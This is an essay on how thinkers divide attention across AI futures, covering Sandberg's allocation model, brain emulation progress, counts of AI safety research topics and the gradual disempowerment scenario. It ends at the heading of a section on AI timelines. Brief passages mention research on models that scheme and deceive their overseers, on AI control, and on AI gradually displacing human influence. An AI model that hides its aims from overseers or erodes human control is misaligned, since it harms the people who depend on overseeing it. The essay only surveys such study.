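Anders Sandberg, who wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shared Hanson's intuition and tested it with a simple model in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* In the model, exactly one of *N* possible scenarios will happen, and scenario *i* has probability *Pᵢ*. A planner divides one unit of effort among the scenarios before knowing which will happen, giving *aᵢ* to scenario *i*. The payoff is the square root of the effort given to the scenario that happens, so returns diminish, and quadrupling that effort only doubles the payoff.

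Sandberg compared rules that make *aᵢ* proportional to *Pᵢ* raised to a power α. If α is 0, every scenario gets the same effort, and if α is 1, effort is proportional to probability. Values above 1 give likely scenarios a larger share of effort than their share of probability. In 2016, Hanson recommended values between 0 and 1. For two scenarios with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, effort is split 50 to 50 when α is 0, 90 to 10 when it is 1, and about 99 to 1 when it is 2.

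Sandberg first drew the true probabilities at random many times and let the planner know them. With two scenarios, an even split of attention always scores 0.71, the square root of a half. Favouring the more likely scenario raises the average to about 0.8 and beats the even split 75 per cent of the time, which is how often the more likely scenario happens. With a hundred scenarios, an even split scores 0.10 and the best rule averages about 0.14. Even then, the even split would have done better in about two cases out of five, because one of the less likely scenarios often happens.

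These results contradicted the intuition that Sandberg shared with Hanson. Sandberg attributed this to the planner having perfect knowledge, whereas nobody really knows how likely AI or emulation is. If the planner's estimates are instead pure noise, an even split of attention is best. Even then, concentrating attention loses fairly little, because the planner occasionally makes a lucky guess that brings a very large benefit. Sandberg likens this to a pundit who studies one future in great detail and is usually wrong, but wins lavish praise on the rare occasion when that future arrives.

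Between these extremes, the planner's estimate is β times the true probability plus (1 − β) times a random one. Sandberg found that when β is a half, the best α is about 2, much as it is for known probabilities, and summarised the pattern as α = 4β. That rule cannot hold when β is 1 and the planner knows the probabilities exactly, because it gives an α of 4 and the exact answer is 2. In the 90-and-10 case, an α of 4 leaves less than 0.02 per cent of the effort for the unlikely scenario.

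The match at a half arises because the planner can take the estimates at face value there. Suppose the planner knows that an estimate of 0.3 is the average of the true probability and a random number from the same distribution. The planner can't tell which of the two was higher, so the best guess at the true probability is 0.3. The best α is therefore exactly 2, just as it is when the probabilities are known. As β rises above a half, the best α at first rises somewhat, because the remaining noise makes the estimates less extreme than the truth, and then returns to 2. Sandberg's rule is a passable summary for β up to about a half and fails above that.

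Finally, Sandberg let the planner spend part of the budget on learning the probabilities before dividing the rest. The gains were surprisingly small. In one version with a hundred scenarios, a quarter of the budget raises β from zero to a half. With estimates that good, the whole budget would pay 0.122, but the remaining three quarters pays only 0.106. A planner who skipped the learning and spread everything evenly would get 0.100. If the information were ten times harder to get, any spending on it would lower the payoff. If it were ten times easier, 1 per cent of the budget would buy nearly perfect estimates and raise the payoff to almost 0.14. (These figures come from solving the model exactly. Sandberg's own curves use a formula for α that doesn't quite follow from the 4β rule, but they led to the same advice.)

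### The exact answer

If the probabilities are known, a short calculation can replace the simulation. When effort is divided in the best way, moving a little of it from one scenario to another cannot raise the expected payoff. The probability of a scenario times its marginal return (the benefit of a little more effort there) must therefore be the same for every scenario. If *u*(*a*) is the payoff from effort *a*, then *Pᵢu′*(*aᵢ*) is the same for every *i*.

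For the square root, the marginal return is 1/(2√*a*), so √*aᵢ* must be proportional to *Pᵢ*, and *aᵢ* to *Pᵢ*². In the 90-and-10 case, extra effort is worth nine times as much on the likely scenario if both have received equal effort. The planner should therefore move effort there until its marginal return is a ninth of the other's. Because the marginal return falls only with the square root of effort, this takes 81 times as much effort on the likely scenario as on the other. The best split is 81 to 1, or about 99% to 1%.

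Other kinds of diminishing returns give different answers. If the payoff is the logarithm of effort, the marginal return is 1/*a*, so attention should be proportional to probability, and a scenario nine times as likely should get nine times the effort. The essay *Focus Your Uncertainty* imagines a television pundit with this kind of payoff, who has 100 minutes to prepare explanations for bond yields rising, falling or staying the same. If the chances were 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the pundit should spend 60, 30 and 10 minutes on them. If the payoff is −1/*a*, the marginal return is 1/*a*², so attention should be proportional to the square root of probability. A scenario nine times as likely should then get three times the effort, a split of 75 to 25.

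| Payoff from effort *a* | What each doubling of effort adds | Best effort is proportional to | Split for 90% and 10% | Odds that justify 100-to-1 attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*a* | 1.41 times as much as the last doubling | *P*² | 99 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| log *a* | the same as the last doubling | *P* | 90 to 10 | 100 to 1 |
| −1/*a* | half as much as the last doubling | √*P* | 75 to 25 | 10,000 to 1 |

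Diminishing returns alone don't support Hanson's claim that attention should be spread more evenly than probability. If returns grow as the square root of effort, they diminish, yet attention should be spread much less evenly than probability. A critic who thought ordinary AI only ten times as likely as emulation could then defend giving it a hundred times the attention. Hanson's claim requires returns that diminish faster than logarithmic ones, so that each doubling of effort on a scenario adds less than the doubling before.

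Hanson's own odds were much closer to even than that. In a passage from the book quoted in Sandberg's review, Hanson expects the analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent overall. If the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, these figures would imply about a one in three chance that they hold, though the inference is loose because both figures are lower bounds. With odds of two to one for ordinary AI, even the square-root rule gives emulation a fifth of the attention. Hanson and the critics could therefore agree about diminishing returns and still disagree widely about how much attention emulation deserves, because they disagree about its probability.

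Doubt about the probabilities is the other reason to spread attention more evenly. The same formulas apply if the planner first adjusts *P* for its unreliability. Suppose events that a forecaster calls 90 per cent likely happen only 70 per cent of the time. The planner should then use 70 and 30 per cent, and the square-root rule gives a split of about 84 to 16, which is more even than the forecaster's 90 to 10. Overconfident forecasts about distant technology are common, so this may be a better argument for Hanson's conclusion than diminishing returns.

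Nobody has measured how returns diminish in the study of future scenarios. Matching attention to probability, as Hanson suggested in 2019, is a fairly safe compromise. In the 90-and-10 case, if the true payoff is the square root, matching loses as much value as cutting the budget by 4 per cent. If the true payoff is the logarithm, following the square-root rule loses as much as a 12 per cent cut.

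The calculation so far assumes that an hour of study is equally useful on either scenario. In *Rah Simple Scenarios*, Hanson argues for choosing some scenarios partly because they are easy to analyse. Economists often start from perfectly competitive markets for this reason, even though most markets are not like that. Sandberg thinks emulation has a similar advantage, because neuroscience and economics apply much more to a society of copied brains than to minds that engineers design from scratch. If an hour on emulation taught three times as much as an hour on ordinary AI, at odds of ten to one the square-root rule would give ordinary AI about 11 times as much attention as emulation, instead of 100 times.

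Sandberg ended up agreeing with Hanson that thinkers should cluster less. He reasoned that the number of possible futures is very large, returns to most forecasting fall steeply, and more work on the probabilities soon stops helping. Those are sensible premises for studying the future, but his conclusion rests on them, not on the simulations with known probabilities.

### Manning's case for company

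Manning shares some of Hanson's frustration. He doubts that another opinion will add much to a question that clever people have argued about for 200 years without new evidence or methods. But Manning thinks scholars have better reasons than status for clustering.

Thinkers cluster on the same topics partly because they enjoy talking to people who know the subject, and partly because work on an accepted topic is more likely to be read. By contrast, some topics in ancient history get a serious contribution only about once every twenty years. By the time a reply appears, whoever wrote the last important article may have forgotten the details, and whoever wrote the one before that has retired.

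Manning's other reason is that a community makes progress much more likely. People are bad at seeing the weaknesses in their own ideas. Cryptographers say that anyone can invent a cipher they cannot break themselves. Colleagues find the flaws and bring methods from other fields, and the need to publish pushes them to contribute something of their own. Manning therefore puts little trust in lone geniuses.

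Hanson had partly anticipated this in the original post. He accepted that a topic sometimes needs a critical mass of people, but he saw little evidence that this one did. He argued against it by saying that even his own work on the book had run into sharply diminishing returns.

That is weak evidence against Manning. An author working alone may run out of ideas because nobody else is supplying any, and what he adds in his hundredth hour is a poor guide to what a good critic would add in the first. Hanson does seem to have acted on his own argument, though. In a grant proposal that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, posted online, he offered to spend three years analysing a scenario in which AI comes from steadily accumulating software instead of emulation.

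Planners can be right to ignore a scenario if studying it is useless below a critical threshold of effort. Suppose that in the 90-and-10 case they learn nothing about a scenario until it receives a tenth of all the effort, and that from then on the value of studying it is the square root of its share. Putting everything on the likely scenario yields 0.900, while giving the unlikely one its minimum tenth yields only 0.885. With a hundred scenarios and the same threshold, planners could usefully study at most ten.

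But the threshold Manning describes is an absolute number of people, and probably a small one. A dozen scholars could read and criticise each other's work on emulation, and if thousands of people think seriously about the future, a dozen is less than 1 per cent of them. As with the solar analysts, the benefit of having colleagues is a much better reason to add a tenth person than an eightieth, so Manning's argument is mostly a reason for a few more people to join Hanson in studying emulation.

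### Where the two scenarios stand in 2026

Ordinary AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and AI systems have since solved well-known open problems. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts spending on AI research and development in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spending on brain emulation probably in the low tens of millions a year. This ratio of roughly ten thousand to one compares spending on building the technologies, whereas Hanson compared how much people thought about their consequences, so it doesn't test the estimate of a hundred.

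The number of people building emulations is also small. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even counting those in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. They distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

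By that standard, nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of any animal. Biologists have had a full wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons, for nearly four decades. The best model of the worm can move in basic ways but cannot learn. Incomplete recording is a large part of the problem. According to the online summary of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, researchers have recorded individual neurons across only about half of the worm's nervous system and about 80 per cent of the larval zebrafish brain.

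Brain emulation has advanced furthest in the fruit fly. Researchers completed a map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024, and another team published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord in September 2026. The male map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Philip Shiu and colleagues had already turned the female map into a working model. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its proboscis to feed.

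The model takes only the connections and the number of contacts from the map. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that a second computer model predicted whether each contact excites or inhibits, and that every neuron has the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure these for every neuron. Tests on live flies confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others.

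In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body that walks, cleans its head and feeds. The company plans to emulate a mouse, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the brain model was based on one Shiu's team had already published, and that Eon had not released the link to the body, which was the new part.

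The male map prompted more demonstrations in September, including a virtual fly that appeared to play the VR game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations with available code and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of these did not run the full loop from senses to movement, and the game-playing fly had trained on one song and made little use of what it saw.

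Larger brains are much further off. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) explains that the researchers had to guess the wiring from a brain scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, and that the model ran at 1/120th of natural speed for about five minutes of simulated time. But mapping is getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would cost more than $7 billion and take up to 17 years. The essay estimates that $100 million and about five years might now be enough.

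The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) reports estimates of three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations, and a few decades for a human one. The Asimov Press essay also expects a human emulation within the next few decades. The two forecasts agree less than they seem to, because they come largely from the same group. The essay's author led the *State of Brain Emulation* project, and an Allen Institute scientist co-wrote the project's report. Shiu, who also co-wrote that report, owns shares in Eon.

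The memo accepts those dates for emulation and predicts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, will probably arrive within five to ten years. Ordinary AI will very likely come first. Even if it arrived tomorrow and took over the research, the memo estimates that a human emulation would still take about a year or more, because software cannot eliminate the time needed to prepare and scan brain tissue.

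### Why the order of arrival doesn't settle the dispute

Ordinary AI coming first would be only weak evidence for Hanson's critics. Suppose Hanson gave emulation a one in three chance of coming first, and a critic gave it one in a hundred. Hanson would then have given ordinary AI a 67 per cent chance, and the critic 99 per cent. Someone who found the two views equally credible beforehand should afterwards favour the critic by about 60 to 40. At Hanson's odds, giving emulation far more than 1 per cent of the attention would still have been the right decision in 2016, even if ordinary AI later came first.

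The order also depends partly on where the money went. The forecast for emulation in the memo assumes today's modest funding, and the memo says that spending on the scale of AI's would bring the date meaningfully closer. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times the field's current annual spending, although progress would probably not speed up in proportion, according to the memo. Attention to a scenario can attract people who want to build it, so thinkers who focused on ordinary AI may have made their own forecast a little more accurate. The effect was probably not decisive, because ordinary AI was also earning money and producing results that attracted investors whatever futurists thought.

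Studying a scenario can be useful even if it never happens, a possibility that Sandberg's model excludes. In the review of Hanson's book, Sandberg argues that the central economic point holds for both emulations and ordinary AI. If owners can copy workers as easily as software, they can turn capital almost directly into labour, and the economy could grow extremely fast. An economist who worked this out for emulations would also have learned something about a future with ordinary AI instead. How much attention Hanson's neglected scenario deserved therefore depends on how many of its lessons also apply to ordinary AI, and on whether the people studying ordinary AI would have learned them anyway.

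## Which AI risks researchers study

Several research teams have counted the topics of AI safety papers, and each found that a few topics account for most of the work. The teams disagree about which topics are neglected, largely because they searched in different places and meant different things by "safety".

### What the papers are about

The most recent count of safety research is *Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026), which covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Language models classified the papers using their titles and abstracts. A paper counted as safety research if it was mainly about understanding highly capable systems, making them behave as intended, or protecting against their misuse and loss of control. The models identified 2,182 such papers, including 34 from 2020 and 1,282 from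 2025.

Three topics make up 72 per cent of them. Interpretability (34.9 per cent) is the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, for example by finding the internal signals that stand for a particular concept. In red-teaming (19.3 per cent), researchers attack a model to find requests that make it misbehave. Alignment training (18.2 per cent) adjusts a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. In the best-known method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer.

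Only 28 papers (1.3 per cent) were mainly about one of four subjects closely tied to catastrophe. Fourteen covered scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers. Eleven covered tests for dangerous capabilities, two covered control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it worked against its developers), and one covered biological risks.

The count of 28 papers probably understates how much research was motivated by concern about catastrophe. Silva assigned each paper to one main topic, and the largest topics are methods rather than dangers. A paper that attacks a model to see whether it will help build a biological weapon might count as red-teaming, and one that looks for signs of deception in a model's internals might count as interpretability. The sample also excludes the conferences' tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities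 would naturally appear.

The mix of topics has changed as the field has grown. Interpretability and closely related work fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, although the number of these papers rose from about 19 to more than 400. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal decision-makers would behave, fell from 18 per cent to less than 1 per cent, although the number of papers rose slightly, from about six to about eight.

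Silva was mainly interested in racial harm. Eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that some of this follows from the definition, which usually classes social bias as ethics. But 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts also mention harm to people, compared with 11 per cent of the safety abstracts.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, looked for research on two other harms: deskilling, the loss of skills that people no longer practise because AI does the work, and addiction to AI assistants. They searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers from the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned safety, but only 10 concerned cognitive or mental health. Two of those 10 were about addiction and none were about deskilling. Seven leading AI developers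 also gave these harms little attention in the technical documents they published from 2022 to 2025.

A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and Chalkidis and Søgaard present theirs as a guide to trends. The people who build and train the models publish very little about deskilling, but researchers elsewhere do study it. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite many studies from outside these conferences, including one in which doctors who had become used to AI assistance got worse at colonoscopies.

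In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined research on harms that appear after a product's release. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large AI companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They then used keyword searches to find papers on high-risk uses, such as medicine and finance, and on problems such as misinformation, persuasion and false answers. These made up 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. The universities produced 53 papers on misinformation and the companies 8, though the universities published only about 2.3 times as many papers overall. No paper from either group covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

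The 4 and 6 per cent are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Judging by the published tables, roughly a sixth of the safety papers concerned one of these areas, though a paper that matched several keyword lists would count more than once. That share is higher, but still modest for such a broad set of problems.

An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covered only the leading companies. It found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent were on making better use of human feedback and 24 per cent were on interpretability. None were on control or on the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other.

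### Two opposite complaints

Existential risk is the danger of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. People complain that concern about such catastrophes, which they consider unlikely, takes talent, money and attention from harms that AI already causes, especially to marginalised people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "distraction argument". The opposite complaint is that reviewed papers hardly deal with catastrophe. Silva makes both complaints in the same paper.

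Both complaints could be right, because they are about different kinds of attention. The first is largely about public debate, policy and money. Silva notes that AI developers' own safety rules concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that only two of the companies in one review, NVIDIA and Cohere, covered discrimination. The second is about what researchers publish at conferences, where a paper on how to attack a chatbot may never mention extinction.

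The conference papers show little sign that safety has displaced ethics. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total throughout the six years Silva covers, and grew in number from 318 to 1,213. But at the machine-learning and language conferences, their share had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. A steady overall share also can't show how much ethics would have grown if safety had not become fashionable, and the figures don't include grants or newspaper coverage.

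Whether existential risk seems to get too much or too little attention can depend on which papers are counted. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that talk of existential risk had overshadowed decades of ordinary engineering. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from searches completed in November 2023. The largest group was about errors caused by noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data. Only a few discussed existential risk directly.

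The review searched for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Engineers use "robust" for systems that cope with bad data, so the search was bound to find many papers on that problem. It covered two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, plus papers linked to 11 influential ones. The review acknowledges that it left out most preprints (papers released before peer review) and the online forums where many safety researchers publish. It is good evidence that a broad engineering literature exists, but it cannot show how much attention existential risk gets in the sources it left out.

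*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a later study by the same two researchers, added some of what was missing. It expanded the safety collection to 1,780 papers, partly through preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and compared it with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Words for catastrophic risk were now among the distinctive vocabulary of the safety papers, and the ethics papers did not use them. Work on injustice and facial recognition was distinctive of the ethics papers.

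A language model judged that 95.4 per cent of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field. Most of these papers kept to their own subject, as specialised papers usually do, and only 32 openly rejected the other field's approach. The comparison took its ethics papers from two specialist conferences, although about two thirds of the ethics papers in Silva's count appeared at mainstream ones.

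The relative size of AI safety and AI ethics research depends on how the fields are defined. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics at twelve conferences. Silva found almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over roughly the same years. When Silva checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, only 27 per cent met a narrower definition of safety. Most of the others were about general reliability or were ordinary machine-learning papers.

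### What a count of reviewed papers misses

Many safety researchers do not try to publish at conferences. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, they post their results as preprints, on company websites, or on the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in this field is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write papers for those venues, and were too busy.

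This probably biases the counts against catastrophic risk in particular. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, pointed out that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. The people most alarmed about catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to publish in places the counts don't cover.

The older company count included preprints and papers from company websites, so it gives an idea of how much this matters, though its categories only roughly match Silva's.

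| Main topic | 80 company papers, 2022–24 (Delaney and colleagues) | 2,182 conference papers, 2020–25 (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 0.5% |
| Deliberately building misbehaving models to study | 1% | 0.1% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0% | 0.9% |
| Control | 0% | 0.1% |

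Tests for dangerous capabilities are about twenty times as common among the company papers as among the conference papers. The nine company papers are a small sample, and companies have an obvious reason to test their own products. But a reader who saw only the conference papers would wrongly conclude that almost nobody ran such tests.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of the forums. If they held 300 substantial pieces on Silva's four catastrophic topics and nothing else, adding them would raise those topics from 1.3 to 13 per cent of the total. The real increase would be smaller because the forums also hold a lot of work on other subjects. Counting posts would also be a rough measure of effort, since a post may take an afternoon or a year. The 1.3 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate only for the conferences, not for the whole field.

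Some research never becomes public. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may hold back safety work because it would help competitors or people trying to defeat their safeguards. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. Outsiders who count papers would mistake the missing work for a lack of interest.

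### No agreed measure of importance

The counts can show where papers cluster, but not whether a risk gets less attention than it deserves, because there is no agreed benchmark for the importance of AI risks.

Each group of critics uses a different measure. Chalkidis and Søgaard look at how people use AI. They cite a 2025 survey, based mainly on Reddit posts, that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use. They also cite an analysis of ChatGPT, written with OpenAI, in which practical guidance, writing and looking things up together made up nearly 78 per cent of use. The two sources could lead someone to quite different conclusions about how much to worry about emotional dependence.

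Strauss and colleagues treat lawsuits as an early sign of which harms need research, citing cases over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Silva starts from documented injury to Black communities, such as a medical algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Both approaches have the advantage of relying on actual events, but they give no weight to a catastrophe that has never happened, however likely it is.

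People who worry most about extinction consider the loss so large that even a small chance of it outweighs almost any other harm. Silva quotes the physicist Max Tegmark as saying that once everyone is extinct, the other issues no longer matter. This reasoning depends on probabilities that nobody can check against past cases, and on dates for powerful AI that many people take from others. Two people who agreed on every fact about present harms could still disagree a hundredfold about how to divide the research.

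If the problem is solvable, a first careful technical study of how to train an assistant without eroding its users' skills might well add more than another interpretability paper would, even without a benchmark. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that assistants could ask users questions instead of giving complete answers, but they tried this only on a few toy examples and say it still needs proper testing.

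### Why the topics cluster

A small number of donors pay for much of the independent work. Government agencies have shown limited interest, so most organisations depend on donors who worry about advanced AI. Many of these donors are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses. Transformer therefore has a reason to avoid criticising it, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible than it would be from a publication with nothing to lose, but an article with this funding might still leave things out.

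The same group of donors funds programmes that train newcomers. One such programme, MATS, pairs people early in their careers with established researchers, and its applications rose about twentyfold in three years. Participants usually start on something their mentor already works on. If a few dozen mentors choose the topics for each new group, their preferences will spread quickly, even if nobody is trying to follow a fashion.

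Researchers also know each other socially. In the San Francisco Bay Area and London, they often share offices, friends and homes with colleagues, people at AI companies and people who award grants. Transformer warns that a few ideas can dominate in such a setting because people mistake groupthink for truth. Roytburg and Miller studied a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, in 6,442 papers. More than 80 per cent of the links between co-authors stayed within one field, and 5 per cent of the papers supplied over 85 per cent of the links between the two. These figures show who works with whom, but not whether people chose their topics because of their friends.

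Transformer's main example of a fashion is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular parts of its internal machinery. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest misguided and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language researchers complain that newcomers rediscover existing methods because they don't follow the mainstream conferences. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in a 2024 paper that some academics joined the field because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

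This comes closer to attention herding than anything else in the field, since people apparently joined because others had already made the topic attractive. But interpretability also has practical advantages. Delaney and colleagues point out that it lends itself to publication and does not require the largest models, which many universities cannot afford. A method for looking inside models could also help with many risks. Google DeepMind scaled back some of its mechanistic work while Transformer was preparing the article, so at least one large employer was willing to move away from a popular topic.

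According to Delaney and colleagues, companies choose topics that improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation, or make their products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful, which may explain why companies published so much about it. Delaney and colleagues expected little growth in research on interactions between AI systems, on deliberately misbehaving models, or on systems that are safe by design, because companies would gain little from it. Strauss and colleagues add that companies hold the best data on harms from their products and have good commercial reasons not to publish it. They also blame an ideology of existential risk for drawing attention away from everyday use.

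Chalkidis and Søgaard give a similar list of reasons for the neglect of deskilling and addiction, and acknowledge that it rests largely on their own perception. Besides regulation and profit, they mention that universities follow the companies' lead and that researchers prefer problems where they expect progress. They also stress that some harms are easier to see than others. A classifier can flag an insult in a single answer, but addiction might show only over months of conversation, and a skill can fade without leaving a trace in the text.

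Silva's figures support this last explanation. Almost 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automatic measurements, while about 1 per cent studied people and 0.4 per cent audited a system. An experiment on a model can finish in days and be repeated by another team, whereas a study of whether office workers lose their skills needs volunteers, a comparison group and perhaps a year. Much of this clustering may therefore not involve herding.

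The likely causes call for two different remedies, neither of which would come from persuading researchers to be more adventurous. Delaney and colleagues want outside funders to support different lines of research from those the companies pursue. Strauss and colleagues want independent researchers to have protected access to records of how people use AI products, which would make it easier to study harms that occur after release.

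### The case for a concentrated field

A close network can help a small field that has to work fast. Researchers who know each other can share unfinished results, find collaborators and get criticism within days. Alex Altair, who recruited for a new research team, told Transformer that someone he knows can start much sooner than a stranger, who first has to be vetted. For roughly a decade almost nobody else worked on the subject, so a close network may have been the only way to keep it going. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum also host detailed discussions that are rare in traditional venues, according to Transformer.

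It isn't clear that conferences filter research better than forums do. Reviewers in computer science are overworked and unpaid, and some have had ChatGPT write their reviews. A fast, friendly forum may catch more mistakes than a slow, careless review.

This defence was stronger when the field was small, and 761 conference papers on interpretability are far more than a critical mass requires. Speed also helps only if the criticism is good, and people who share assumptions are likely to miss the same errors. In 2025, a group of researchers warned that studies of scheming risked repeating the mistakes of scientists who taught apes sign language and read too much into what the apes did. Many of the scheming papers came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon. The critics took the risk of scheming seriously and asked for stricter experiments.

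Researchers have better reason to share methods and results than to share a topic. People studying six different risks could still meet every week and read each other's drafts. A funder who wanted to keep the benefits of a close community could pay for work on new topics within it and bring in outsiders to check the results.

### How gradual disempowerment caught on

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to a neglected scenario in which people lose their influence little by little, without a plot or a moment of takeover. The paper argued that discussion of AI risk had largely concentrated on deliberate misuse and on a sudden takeover by AI, but it gave no count to support this.

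The argument assumes that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run them. If AI becomes cheaper and better at most work, firms that insist on human staff lose business to firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of income, so ordinary consumers have less power to decide what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, and automated police will not refuse an unjust order. Companies can also use their growing wealth to lobby for more automation. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, until people can no longer change course or perhaps even meet their basic needs.

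Voters could notice and stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual remedies can backfire. If the state hands out the wealth that AI creates, for example, citizens depend on a government that no longer needs them. Judging whether this outweighs the power of elections takes political science as much as computer science, and the researchers call for help from economists, sociologists, anthropologists and others.

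Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already distinguished between "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risks in a 2024 preprint, but the subject acquired a widely used name and a small literature in the months after January 2025. By August 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) had included gradual loss of control in a survey of routes to catastrophe, with a flowchart based on a gradual disempowerment scenario. The flowchart runs from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford what they need to survive. A year later, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) described gradual scenarios as a new class and cited four works from 2025 that adopted the idea, two of which it criticised.

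The scenario also reached students. Collins compiled *A gradual disempowerment reading list* after taking a course from BlueDot, which teaches newcomers about AI safety. One personal list is weak evidence, but it shows how a topic can spread through the same kind of training that may narrow the field.

Why this scenario succeeded is harder to establish. The argument may have been good, and the spread of AI into ordinary jobs made it easier to imagine. The people who proposed it were also well placed to be heard. Krueger was one of them, and two others, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did Kasirzadeh. Someone outside the network with the same idea might have waited much longer for a response, but there is no way to test this. There are also too few papers to show whether later writers took up the scenario because of the argument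 or because of who made it.

The conference counts are unlikely to show how much researchers study gradual disempowerment. Silva's list of 19 safety topics has no entry for it. The nearest topics are probably interactions between AI systems, with 19 papers, and strategy and forecasting, with 6. If the economists and political scientists whom Kulveit and colleagues hoped to recruit take up the subject, they will mostly publish in their own journals, which the conference counts don't cover.

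## AI timelines and whom forecasters follow

How urgent these risks look depends partly on when powerful AI will arrive. An AI timeline is a forecast of that date. A full timeline gives a probability for every year, but people usually quote only the median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached some milestone. One forecaster's milestone is AI that can write all of a company's software, while another's is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do almost any mental work at least as well as people. These two milestones could be years apart.

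Making an AI timeline takes a lot of work, because the forecaster has to judge how fast computing power and spending will grow, how fast algorithms will improve, and what today's systems still can't do. Someone choosing a degree needs a date but rarely has months to work one out, so it is sensible to use someone else's. This becomes a problem when people present that date as their own estimate. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had formed an independent view. If so, people would become overconfident, because they were treating each other's numbers as new evidence when all the numbers came from perhaps ten people.

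### Whom people named in 2022

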